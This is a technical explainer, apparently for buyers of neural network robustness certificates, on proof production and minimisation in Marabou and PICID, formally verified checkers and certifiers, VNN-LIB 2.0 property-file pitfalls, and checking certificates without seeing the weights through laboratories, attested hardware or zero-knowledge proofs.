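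Most of those vectors belong to lemmas that the verifier learned and never used. The minimisation method works backwards from each leaf.

1. Compute the leaf's sum and note which bounds determine its highest value. If a lemma supplied one of those bounds, mark it as needed.
2. Do the same for the vector inside each needed lemma, looking only at lemmas that Marabou learned earlier.
3. Look for slack. If the highest value is well below zero, replace the bound from a lemma with the looser bound in the original query. If the value stays negative, the leaf doesn't need that lemma.
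4. Delete the lemmas that no leaf needs, as soon as Marabou has finished with their part of the tree.

In the two-neuron example, Marabou would probably also derive h1 ≤ 2, by the same reasoning as h2 ≤ 2. None of the three leaves uses that bound, so steps 1 and 2 remove it. If the original query had included the bound h2 ≤ 2.5, step 3 would also remove the lemma h2 ≤ 2, since the first leaf would still give 0 + 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

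Isac and colleagues tried several variants on six problem sets. The table shows averages before and after minimisation for the variant they rate best, with times in seconds.

| Problem set | Neurons with activation functions | Vectors in the proof | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | 266 → 288 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | 87 → 105 |
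| CORA (MNIST digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | 1,278 → 1,406 |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 61 → 60 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 15.9 |

Proofs shrank by 37% to 82% and checking time fell by about 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer on five of the sets and was slightly faster on MaxLeaky. The averages include only queries that every variant solved, so they leave out the hardest ones.

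The savings also let Marabou finish more queries. On ACAS Xu, the simplest variant, which skips step 3, proved 107 queries instead of 82 and never ran out of memory, although 29 queries now hit the five-hour time limit. One query failed with every variant, either because the checker rejected its proof or because memory ran out. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability, as in 2022.

The CORA row is the closest to a vendor's robustness certificate, because it concerns pictures and a per-pixel radius. Before minimisation, checking these proofs took longer than finding them, so an acquirer cannot assume that checking is quick. Isac and colleagues made the queries easier by splitting each one into nine, one for each wrong digit, but the best variant still proved only 122 of the 189 parts within five hours per part on one processor core. A picture is certified only when all nine of its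 parts are proved, so the share of pictures with a complete proof may be well below 122 in 189.

### The precedent in SAT solving

Proofs are much more common in SAT solving, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Like neural network verifiers, SAT solvers answer "sat" or "unsat" and are complicated programs optimised for speed. The yearly SAT Competition came to require checkable proofs of "unsat" answers, and the organisers of VNN-COMP would like to do the same.

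A SAT proof is a list of clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, and it ends with the empty clause, a plain contradiction. The tree for the two-neuron network translates directly. Let a1 stand for "neuron 1 is active" and a2 for "neuron 2 is active". The three leaves rule out three combinations, which gives the clauses

a1
not a1, or a2
not a1, or not a2

The last two clauses together imply "not a1", because if a1 were true, a2 would have to be both true and false. This contradicts the first clause, so no combination is left.

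This part of the proof contains no numbers, so rounding cannot affect it. The numbers are all in the leaves, which is why proofs are harder to produce for networks than for formulas. A network's ONNX file also has no single agreed meaning, unlike a formula.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that writes proofs. CaDiCaL sets neurons to active or inactive, Marabou checks the linear constraints for contradictions, and PICID merges both proofs into one file in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program, Carcara, can then check the file. Carcara has a much smaller code base than PICID and uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic, though nobody has formally verified it.

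Carcara accepted over 99% of PICID's proofs. PICID also gave one wrong answer, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that could have caused the error. A proof check can expose a false "unsat" on the network that the acquirer wants to certify, whereas planted counterexamples can do so only on specially built test networks.

PICID also uses its proofs to speed up the search. Suppose Marabou reaches a contradiction after setting 20 neurons, but the Farkas vector and the lemmas behind it depend on only three of those settings. PICID then records a clause that rules out those three together, and CaDiCaL never tries that combination again, however the other 17 neurons are set. Each clause has its own proof, so this shortcut doesn't enlarge the trusted base.

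*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses such clauses from one query to the next. The paper's version of Marabou was up to 1.9 times as fast on sequences of related queries, such as searches for the largest safe radius around a picture. A clause remains valid if the new query uses the same network and its input and output constraints are at least as strict. A clause learned at radius 0.1 therefore still holds at 0.05 but may fail at 0.2. If a vendor submits proofs from such a sequence, each file must also include the proofs of the clauses it inherited, or the checker has to accept those clauses without proof.

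### Why the fastest verifiers mostly lack proofs

Only a handful of neural network verifiers can produce proofs, according to the PICID paper, and their proofs vary in detail. Some leave out many steps, which the checker then has to work out. If a file records only the splits, for example, the checker has to find the contradiction at every leaf, and users may again have to trust a linear programming solver. A vendor who offers proofs from any tool should say whether the files contain the multipliers.

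The fastest verifiers use bound propagation on a GPU, and they could in principle write proofs. An earlier section replaced ReLU over [−2, 2] with the line z/2 + 1, which gave h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2. If the margin were 3.5 − h1 − h2, this bound would prove the property without any split, since h1 + h2 could never exceed 3. The proof file would need to contain only the two lines and the multipliers. The checker would have to confirm that each line lies on or above the ReLU graph. It can do this by comparing the line with ReLU at −2 and 2, because a straight line that is on or above the graph at both ends is also on or above it in between.

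Marabou's proofs do not yet cover steps of this kind. In the minimisation paper, Isac and colleagues call them inherently more complex to support, because the proof must justify every line that replaces a curve.

Memory and precision add to the difficulty. If a GPU verifier settles a million cases on a network with 100,000 neurons and stores one four-byte number per neuron for each case, the proof takes 400 gigabytes. Many GPU verifiers also compute in single precision, so a checker that uses exact arithmetic would reject any case where the contradiction is smaller than the accumulated rounding error.

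### Proofs for simplified networks

Some verifiers handle large networks by replacing them with smaller ones. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part proof for this approach. One part shows that the property holds for the small network. The other shows that the small network covers everything the original can do, so "unsat" for the small network implies "unsat" for the original.

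They use a method from CORA that removes neurons and adds their range of possible contributions to the next layer. Removing neuron 2 from the two-neuron network leaves a margin of 3 − h1 − r, where r can be anything between 0 and 2. A program can check this replacement just by recomputing the range of h2 and multiplying it by the neuron's weight. The margin can now reach −1, so the smaller network is too loose to prove robustness. The verifier would find an apparent counterexample at (1, 1), compute the original network's margin there as 1, and put neuron 2 back. If the constant were 4.5 instead of 3, the smaller network would have a margin of at least 0.5, and the proof would not have to consider neuron 2's two states.

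The scheme produces proofs only after a verifier has returned "unsat" for the small network. That verifier can be any fast tool, even one that can't produce proofs. A vendor could take the same approach today by using a GPU verifier to find the inputs that look robust, then running a slower, proof-producing verifier only on those. Elboher and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress and have not yet measured proof sizes or running times.

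### Certificates from mixed-integer solvers

MIPVerify and similar tools leave the whole search to a mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi. A complete proof from such a solver would also be a tree with multipliers at the leaves, but it would need another kind of step as well.

The solver has a variable d for each undecided neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. For the two-neuron network, the constraints include h1 ≤ 2·d1 and h2 ≤ 2·d2. Since h1 + h2 is at least 3, it follows that

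2·d1 + 2·d2 ≥ 3, so d1 + d2 ≥ 1.5

Both variables are whole numbers, so their sum must be at least 2. Both neurons are therefore active, and the contradiction 2·x1 ≥ 3 follows as before. No combination of linear constraints can justify rounding 1.5 up to 2, so the checker needs a separate rule for it, and the file must record every place where the solver used that rule.

The resulting constraints are called *cuts*, and solvers generate many of them by various methods. Solvers also simplify the problem before they start, and a complete proof has to justify both the cuts and the simplifications. A log that ends with "infeasible" only records the solver's result without these justifications, so an acquirer should treat it as an ordinary verifier run.

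### What a vendor can supply today

Isac and colleagues included every VNN-COMP problem set on which proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably well, so the six sets give a fair picture of what is possible. The largest network has seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons, and most of the others have fewer than 200 neurons. Marabou's proofs cover ReLU and some other piecewise-linear functions, such as leaky ReLU and max pooling, while PICID currently handles only ReLU. The original method doesn't cover smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, so it can't be applied directly to transformers. A convolutional layer would only add linear equations, but a realistic image classifier has far more neurons than any network in these tests.

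An acquirer can therefore reasonably demand proofs for a small controller or a collision-avoidance network. For a large image classifier, a vendor who says no proof is available is probably telling the truth, and the acquirer has to rely on tests, a second verifier and the arithmetic checks described earlier.

Once a proof is accepted, the acquirer no longer has to trust the verifier's algorithm, code, external solver or arithmetic, but only for the steps that the proof covers. Marabou and PICID both simplify the query before they start recording the proof, and neither proves that the simplification is correct. A mistake in translating a layer into equations would also go unnoticed, because the result would be a valid proof about a different network. For a fully connected ReLU network, the translation is mostly copying out the weights. The acquirer can have someone write a separate program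 to do the translation and compare its equations with those at the root of the proof. If they differ, the vendor has to explain every difference.

The proof provides only theoretical soundness, so the property still has to demand a margin larger than the deployed network's rounding error.

Anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the checker. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program, and doubts about its code and floating-point calculations led to a replacement with formal guarantees. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes the replacement.

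## Checking the checker

With a proof, the acquirer has to trust the checker instead of the verifier. This is an improvement because the checker does only simple arithmetic and no search.

A checker is also small enough for its developers to prove it correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* describes directly verifying a mature verifier such as Marabou as close to infeasible.

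Some developers verify a proof checker and run it on a proof of each answer the neural network verifier gives. Others write a certifier simple enough that they can verify its code, so its answers don't need individual proofs.

### The Imandra checker

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* describes a new checker for Marabou's proofs, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker's developers proved theorems about the program itself. If they had proved them about a mathematical model and written the program separately in C++, the two might have differed.

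The program computes with exact fractions, because a checker that rounds can accept a false proof. Suppose the highest value at some leaf is the sum

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 − 0.5

The exact result is 0.5, which isn't below zero, so the leaf proves nothing. A checker that adds the terms from left to right in double precision loses the 1 to rounding, gets −0.5 and accepts the leaf.

Every floating-point number exactly equals a fraction, so the checker can represent a network's weights without loss. The fractions also stay fairly short, unlike those in an exact search, because each term the checker computes at a leaf is just the product of a multiplier, a weight and a bound. Such a term has roughly three times as many digits as the numbers in the file.

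The most important theorem concerns the leaves. For the two-neuron network with both neurons active, the five equations added up to 2·x1 − s = 0, although x1 is at most 1 and s is at least 3. The Imandra checker writes these two bounds as quantities that cannot be negative, 1 − x1 and s − 3, and adds multiples of them:

(2·x1 − s) + 2·(1 − x1) + (s − 3) = −1

At a counterexample, the first bracket would be zero and the other two at least zero, so the sum could not be −1. The developers proved in Imandra that this argument works for any number of equations and bounds, and that it rules out every solution of the linear constraints in Marabou's query. They call this the certified core.

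They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that each of the eight rules by which Marabou tightens bounds through a ReLU is correct. (The list is longer than the five rules given earlier, mainly because Marabou adds a variable for the difference between each neuron's output and input.)

The developers have not yet proved that the query has no solution whenever the checker accepts the whole tree, which is the theorem an acquirer would want most. Suppose the code that walks through the tree used the bound h1 ≤ 0, which belongs to the case where neuron 1 is inactive, in the active case too. The checker could then accept false proofs, although everything the developers have proved would still be true. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates what they have proved. But the tree walk is only 17 lines of pseudocode, so a programmer can review it by hand.

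The Imandra checker took about 106 seconds per proof on 90 queries about a robot-navigation network, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker, which took 0.05 seconds. Both checkers accepted all 90 proofs, so exact arithmetic never changed the result. The shortened proofs for the MNIST queries described earlier still took 365 seconds each to check. If the same ratio held there, the Imandra checker would need about nine days per query. Many processors could share the work, because the leaves don't depend on one another.

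Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) described the first version in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, when they had proved only some facts of linear algebra for it. This version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu and took less than 40 minutes on every example they ran. They tried two ways of storing vectors and concentrated their proofs on the slower one, which was easier to prove things about. The developers still attribute much of the slowness to such choices, so a faster version seems possible.

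The 2023 version could also save time by accepting some parts of a proof without checking them. If a vendor reports that the checker accepted a proof, the acquirer should ask whether any parts were skipped, or rerun the checker.

### A certifier with verified code

Tobler and colleagues avoid separate proofs by using a Lipschitz constant, which needs no search. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each function must guarantee and a verification program checks that the code meets those guarantees.

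Tobler and colleagues showed that even a simple certifier can be badly wrong. They examined one that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published in 2021 and found two bugs and a rounding problem. To exploit one of the bugs, they trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. To avoid dividing by zero, the certifier adds 10^-9 to the length of a vector before dividing by it. When the weights are very small, this makes the Lipschitz constant it computes much too small. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

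The other bug was that the certifier declared an answer robust at any radius if all the scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. The rounding problem gave networks with extremely small weights a Lipschitz constant of zero, which also made every answer look robust.

#### From a Lipschitz bound to a radius

The *operator norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the values entering the last layer are therefore at most d times the product of the earlier layers' norms apart. The margin of class j over class i depends on the difference between two rows of the last matrix, so it changes by at most L·d, where

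L = ‖M_1‖ · … · ‖M_(n−1)‖ · ‖row j of M_n − row i of M_n‖

The certified radius is the smallest value of margin / L over all rival classes, and the network's answer stays the same at every distance below that radius.

In the two-neuron network, the first layer stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The margin is 3 − h1 − h2, and its coefficient vector (−1, −1) has length √2, so L = √2 · √2 = 2. The margin at the named input is 3, which gives a radius of 3/2 = 1.5. This radius is exact, because the margin reaches zero at (1.5, 0). The corners of the original square are only 1.41 from the centre, so the whole square lies within the radius, and a single division proves the property that took three leaves before.

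The bound can be looser. If the margin is 3 − h1 + h2, L and the certified radius are still 2 and 1.5, but the true radius is about 2.12. The calculation assumes that each layer stretches its input as much as it can, in the direction that reduces the margin most. If eight layers each loosened the bound by the same factor of √2, the certified radius would be a sixteenth of the true one. The method therefore works best on networks trained to keep L small.

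The norms are hard to compute exactly. The older certifier uses the power method, which approaches the norm from below and can return a value that is too small, even without bugs. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. It then takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and takes further square roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the first layer of the two-neuron network, the result is 2 before any iteration, then 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, while the true value is 1.41. Stopping early gives a smaller certified radius that is still valid.

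#### What the proofs cover

Tobler and colleagues proved that their program never computes a Lipschitz constant that is too small. They also proved that if the program accepts an answer at radius ε, no input within Euclidean distance ε of the original receives a different answer. The program uses exact fractions and keeps them short by cutting them to 16 decimal places, allowing for the error.

Tobler and colleagues assume some standard results in the proofs, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms. An expert should check that the Dafny file states these results correctly. The results themselves are not in doubt, but a misstated one could make a false theorem provable.

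The main theorem guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, but not that it is correct, so the vendor still has to compare each answer with the true class. The theorem also assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact, so it does not rule out the false certificates that *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* found.

The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases (the constants added in each layer). Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add and think convolutional layers are possible. They compared their certifier with the older one at fixed radii on three networks. The last two columns give the percentage of test pictures that each certifier certified as robust.

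| Network | Hidden neurons | Radius | Preparation time | Verified code | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74 | 95.76 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65 | 83.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12 | 46.42 |

Switching to verified code lowers the share of pictures certified as robust by at most 0.3 percentage points. On MNIST, the share certified by the verified code is only 1.72 points below the share that withstood several adversarial attacks, so the certifier can't be missing many robust pictures.

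The restriction to simple networks lowers certified accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 35.95% of the pictures correctly with a verified certificate. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% at the same radius for more advanced networks with an unverified certifier.

### Bound propagation in a proof assistant

The fastest verifiers use bound propagation, which neither program covers. George and colleagues are working on this in TorchLean, a framework for Lean 4. Lean is a theorem prover that checks every proof with a small trusted program called the kernel. They have proved that interval propagation is sound and are still working on the full α,β-CROWN method.

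TorchLean can also check CROWN-style certificates from outside tools, so a vendor could compute the bounds with a fast, unverified program and have Lean check them. TorchLean uses one definition of the network to run, train and verify it, and can evaluate that definition with exact numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. If the vendor builds and runs the network in TorchLean, there is no export step between the network that runs and the one that the prover analyses. The proofs still don't cover the GPU routines.

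An acquirer should ask which steps have a soundness theorem, because a bound calculation written in Lean can contain the same mistakes as one written in Python until somebody proves it correct.

### Choosing between a proof and a verified certifier

| | Marabou proof with Imandra checker | Verified Lipschitz certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Box, with a limit for each pixel | Euclidean ball |
| Tightness | Can prove any true property of a ReLU network, given enough time | Depends on how small training has kept L |
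| Largest network tested | 1,750 neurons for the proofs; the published checker timings are for a robot-navigation network | 1,664 hidden neurons, no biases |
| Cost | A search for each input, then about 106 seconds of checking in the published test | Up to 19 hours once per network, then about 8 milliseconds per answer |
| Trusted software and assumptions | Imandra, the unproved tree walk, Marabou's simplification of the query | Dafny and its compiler, the assumed mathematical facts |

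At these speeds, checking 1,000 certificates takes about 29 hours with the Imandra checker and 8 seconds with the Lipschitz certifier, excluding search and preparation time. The figures come from different networks, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

The Lipschitz certifier is also fast enough to run inside the deployed system, since it uses only the scores, the radius and the precomputed constants. It can therefore certify new pictures from the camera, which a certificate for a fixed list of pictures almost never covers. The system could then act only on answers that the certifier accepts.

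For a per-pixel radius, though, the acquirer will usually need the proof, because the Euclidean radii that the Lipschitz certifier reached on images are far too small to cover a useful box of per-pixel changes. A vendor with an ordinary network would also have to train a new network to use that certifier.

### From the ONNX file to the equations

The Imandra checker takes a list of equations and bounds as input, and the Lipschitz certifier takes a list of matrices. Another program has to produce each list from the network file, and that program might have a bug, such as reading a matrix row by row when the file stores it column by column.

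Nobody can currently prove such a translation correct for ONNX in general, because ONNX has no formal semantics to compare the equations with. Errors can also arise during export to ONNX. George and colleagues note that some export tools run the network once and record the operations it performs. The resulting file may omit branches that this run did not take.

Marabou's proofs reach the Imandra checker as text files. A double-precision number needs up to 17 significant decimal digits to survive conversion to text and back. If the exporting program writes fewer, the checker can verify a slightly different network, even though its arithmetic is exact.

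The acquirer can test the translation of fully connected layers thoroughly. Before its ReLUs, a layer with 784 inputs computes a linear function plus a constant. The values at 785 points determine this function, as long as no point is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. The acquirer can run the ONNX file on 785 random pictures and compare the first layer's values before the ReLUs with the equations. If they agree at all these points, they agree everywhere, apart from rounding error. Later layers need the same comparison, with enough variety in the values that reach them.

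### What VNN-LIB 2.0 settles

The verifier, not the checker, normally reads the property file and turns it into bounds and equations, so a mistake in the verifier's parser leads to a valid proof of a different property.

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB makes such mistakes less likely. Roy and colleagues wrote a grammar for it that lets a program determine whether a file is valid. The standard's type system rejects files whose parts don't fit together, such as one that refers to row 0 of an image without giving a column. Its semantics defines which mathematical problem each valid file describes. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, another theorem prover, so that developers can prove that their parsers and verifiers conform to it.

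Nobody has yet defined exactly what an ONNX file computes, so Roy and colleagues based the VNN-LIB semantics on a *network theory*, a list of everything a model format must supply, including its number types and the function that each model computes. VNN-LIB defines a counterexample in terms of that function. A property of an ONNX model will therefore have no exact meaning until somebody defines the function for ONNX.

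Version 2.0 also lets a property refer to several networks. Under version 1.0, a vendor that delivered preprocessing and classification as two ONNX files had to merge them before verification, so the verified file was not one of the delivered files.

The declared number type matters here too. If the file declares float32, the property concerns 32-bit floating-point numbers. A verifier that accepts the file but treats the arithmetic as exact checks a different property, so a proof of its result does not establish the property in the file.

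The acquirer should find out which file the verifier read. Ladner and colleagues report that tools in the 2026 competition fell back to the VNN-LIB 1.0 file when the newer one contained something they didn't recognise. The vendor should also record the VNN-LIB and ONNX versions, which Roy and colleagues say people sometimes omit. A VNN-LIB 2.0 file doesn't name a particular ONNX file, so the certificate needs the hashes of both the VNN-LIB and ONNX files.

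### A correct proof of the wrong property

Take a classifier with one input x and three classes:

tank = 0.5
tractor = ReLU(x)
truck = ReLU(−x)

The named input is 0, the correct answer is "tank", and the radius is 1. At x = 0.8 the tractor's score is 0.8, so the network isn't robust. On half of the interval, the tank's score isn't the highest.

The property file has to describe a counterexample, an input on which the tractor *or* the truck reaches the tank's score. With the scores numbered 0, 1 and 2, the correct line is

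(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))

Suppose the vendor writes two lines instead:

(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
(assert (>= Y[2] Y[0]))

VNN-LIB requires all assertions to hold simultaneously, so a counterexample now has to make both rivals reach the tank's score. This is impossible because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never both positive. A sound verifier returns "unsat" and can supply a correct proof with two leaves. If the tractor's neuron is inactive, its score is 0, which is below 0.5. If the neuron is active, x is at least 0, so the truck's score is 0. An exact, fully verified checker would accept this proof, and the file also satisfies the grammar and type system of VNN-LIB 2.0.

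The acquirer can catch this mistake by running the vendor's property file on a few trivial networks, each of which gives the same wrong answer for every input. One network might score the tank 0, the tractor 1 and the truck −1, and another might swap the last two scores. A correct file yields "sat" each time, but the faulty file yields "unsat". VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the test easy because a property file describes a network only by the types and shapes of its inputs and outputs. The test also catches an empty region, a property that somebody forgot to negate, and a wrong class label.

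It does not detect a box that is too small or in the wrong place. A short script can catch these errors by reading the lower and upper bounds from the file, undoing the preprocessing, and comparing the bounds with the named picture and the radius in the contract.

A contract may be about something that the network's inputs don't represent directly, a problem Cordeiro and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. A contract might require the system to recognise a tank in light rain or from 10% further away, but the property file can only constrain the numbers that enter the network. Somebody has to decide which sets of numbers correspond to light rain, and a proof checker can't verify that decision. For example, a per-pixel box of radius 0.03 doesn't contain every picture of a tank in the rain.

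Higher-level specification languages make such decisions easier to review. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two, CAISAR and Vehicle, which let users state a property once and apply it to every picture in a dataset. In Vehicle, the user writes that the correct class must have the highest score for every allowed change to a picture, and software then generates the queries for the verifier. That software becomes part of the trusted base, but an acquirer can check a few dozen lines of Vehicle against the contract, which is hardly possible with a long VNN-LIB file for each picture.

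## Checking a certificate when the vendor withholds the weights

Nearly every check of the vendor's own network described so far requires its weights. A proof file also reveals weights. In the proof for the two-neuron network, for example, equations E1 and E2 contain all the first-layer weights. An acquirer without the weights can still inspect the property file and plant counterexamples in networks of the same architecture, but neither step tests the delivered network.

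A vendor may treat the weights as a trade secret, and a government may classify them. Secrecy also helps security, since exposed weights can make attacks easier and leak information about the training data (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026, *Certified but Private*).

If the vendor withholds the weights, the acquirer has three options. An independent laboratory can run the checker. The vendor can run it on protected hardware that attests which program ran. Or the vendor can commit to the weights and supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs.

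| | Laboratory | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the weights | The laboratory | Nobody but the vendor | Nobody but the vendor |
| Whom or what the acquirer must trust | The laboratory's honesty and skill | The chip, its manufacturer and the checker | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| What it can check | Anything | Anything a program can check | So far, mainly simple bounds on small networks |
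| Cost | Specialists' time | Close to the normal running time, plus set-up | Hundreds of times the normal running time |

### An independent laboratory

The laboratory receives the network under a confidentiality agreement and runs the checks the acquirer would run if it had the weights. It can run the proof checker or a second verifier, perturb the weights, and calculate how much rounding can change the margins. Its report should give the results, the program versions, and the hashes of the network and property files. The network file's hash ties the report to that file without revealing its contents.

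*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) argues that outside auditors are rarely practical because they need specialised staff, strong security and access to trade secrets, and because there is often no auditor that both sides trust. The paper proposes a cryptographic alternative, so it may overemphasise these drawbacks. It also describes auditors with a deep understanding of how models are trained, whereas rerunning a proof checker takes less expertise. A defence ministry may already have a laboratory with cleared staff.

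The acquirer should choose and pay the laboratory, because a laboratory that depends on vendors for business has a reason to be lenient. If the acquirer doubts the result, a second laboratory can repeat the work on a file with the same hash.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in memory that the machine's owner and operating system can't read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An acquirer could use this to check a certificate without seeing the vendor's weights.

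1. The acquirer and the vendor agree on the checker's source code. Each compiles it and confirms that the result has the same hash.
2. The vendor starts the checker on the protected machine and loads the network, the property file and the proof.
3. The checker hashes the network and property files, builds the equations from them, and checks the proof against those equations.
4. It outputs the two hashes and either "accepted" or "rejected". The processor signs this output together with the checker's own hash.
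5. The acquirer verifies the signature and compares the checker's hash with its own copy.

The third step matters because a checker that took the equations from the proof file could accept a valid proof about some other network.

The vendor would benefit from a false report and may keep the machine on its own premises, so the chip has to withstand an attacker with physical access. In 2018 researchers extracted the signing key from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran. The acquirer can lower the risk by insisting that the machine be kept in a data centre the vendor doesn't control and by rejecting signatures from processors with known flaws.

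### Committing to the weights

A *commitment* is a short value that the vendor publishes to fix the weights without revealing them. It must be *hiding*, so that nobody can work out the weights from it, and *binding*, so that the vendor can't later present different weights that match it. In practice, a hash of the network file together with a long random string has both properties. Without the random string, an outsider could hash likely candidates, such as publicly available networks, and look for a match.

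A plain hash is awkward for proving anything about the hidden numbers, so zero-knowledge systems use commitments that support arithmetic. A standard one, the Pedersen commitment, hides a whole number w as

C(w, r) = g^w · h^r

where r is a random number and all calculations are modulo a large prime. The values g and h are public, but nobody may know which power of g gives h. (The vendor first turns the weights into whole numbers by scaling them, so that 0.75 might become 12,288.) Multiplying two commitments adds the hidden numbers:

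C(w1, r1) · C(w2, r2) = C(w1 + w2, r1 + r2)

### A zero-knowledge proof, step by step

Take the leaf of the two-neuron proof where both neurons are active. The checker adds the equations, and the coefficient of x2 in the total is the sum of two weights, w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. Suppose the vendor has committed to both weights and to the result k = 0, and wants to prove that k = w1 + w2 without revealing any of the three. The acquirer computes

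D = C(w1, r1) · C(w2, r2) / C(k, r3)

If the claim is true, the powers of g cancel and D = h^t, where t = r1 + r2 − r3. The vendor now only has to show that it knows t.

1. The vendor picks a random number u and sends T = h^u.
2. The acquirer sends a random number e, called the challenge.
3. The vendor replies with z = u + e·t.
4. The acquirer accepts if h^z = T · D^e.

An honest vendor always passes, because h^(u + e·t) = h^u · (h^t)^e. If k is wrong, the vendor can answer at most one challenge for a given T, because answering two would let it work out which power of g gives h. With 2^128 possible challenges, the vendor has practically no chance of guessing the right one in advance. The reply z doesn't reveal t, because the random u masks it.

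The vendor usually computes e as a hash of T and the commitments, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages and anyone can check the finished file later.

The multipliers at this leaf are all 1. In general they would be secret too, and proving that the product of two hidden numbers is correct takes a longer exchange of the same kind. To prove that a hidden number isn't negative, the vendor can show that it appears in a public table of allowed values.

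### Why the vendor proves the check and not the search

To check this leaf, a program multiplies five equations in seven variables by the numbers in the Farkas vector, which takes 35 products, and adds the results. It then splits each coefficient of the sum into a positive and a negative part, so it can apply the bounds without branching to select the upper or lower one. Finally, it tests whether the highest value the sum can take is below zero. The sequence of steps is the same for any weights, so it reveals nothing about them.

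The search that found the multipliers has no such fixed list. Each step of the simplex algorithm depends on the current numbers, and the verifier chooses which neuron to split. A zero-knowledge proof of the search would have to justify every choice, including the unsuccessful ones, without revealing what was chosen. The acquirer doesn't need that proof, because multipliers that pass the check are valid however the vendor found them. The vendor can therefore run the search in the ordinary way and prove only that the multipliers pass the check.

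In *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022) showed how a prover who has an ordinary proof that a logical formula has no solution can show in zero knowledge that the proof is valid. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) explains that the other side learns only that a proof exists, how long it is and how large its largest clause is. It names the prover's memory as the main limit.

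For the two-neuron network, this method could cover the logical part of the proof, such as deriving "a2" from "a1" and "not a1, or a2", but not the arithmetic at the leaves. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the approach to SMT formulas, the broader class to which PICID's proofs belong, but nobody appears to have checked a Marabou or PICID proof in zero knowledge. The vendor would also have to prove that the hidden equations come from the committed weights. For secret programs, the corresponding step is translating the program into a formula, which *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving* treats as a separate problem.

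### Systems for neural networks

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a zero-knowledge system for fairness certificates, which are meant to show that attributes such as race or gender don't affect a network's decision. The underlying calculation is close to local robustness, and Zhong and colleagues know of no earlier zero-knowledge system that can certify robustness. FairProof handles fully connected ReLU networks and enumerates combinations of active and inactive neurons, so its running time grows exponentially. When Zhong and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons, four of five runs took more than an hour and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes. For this test, they had to rewrite a part of FairProof that its developers never released.

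Their own system, PANDA, uses CROWN's bound propagation instead. The vendor runs CROWN outside the proof, commits to the weights and every intermediate number, and proves that the numbers are consistent. For each ReLU, checking the upper straight line at the two ends of the neuron's range is enough, as before. For S-shaped functions such as tanh, PANDA checks the line at the two ends and at the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. Revealing which of these points lie inside the range would leak information about the weights, so PANDA uses one set of conditions that covers every case.

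The table shows times for one input on one processor core, as Zhong and colleagues measured them.

| System and hidden neurons | Activation | Proving (s) | Checking (s) | Proof size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, 8 and 2 | ReLU | 66 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PANDA, 8 and 2 | ReLU | 35 | 1.2 | 4 |
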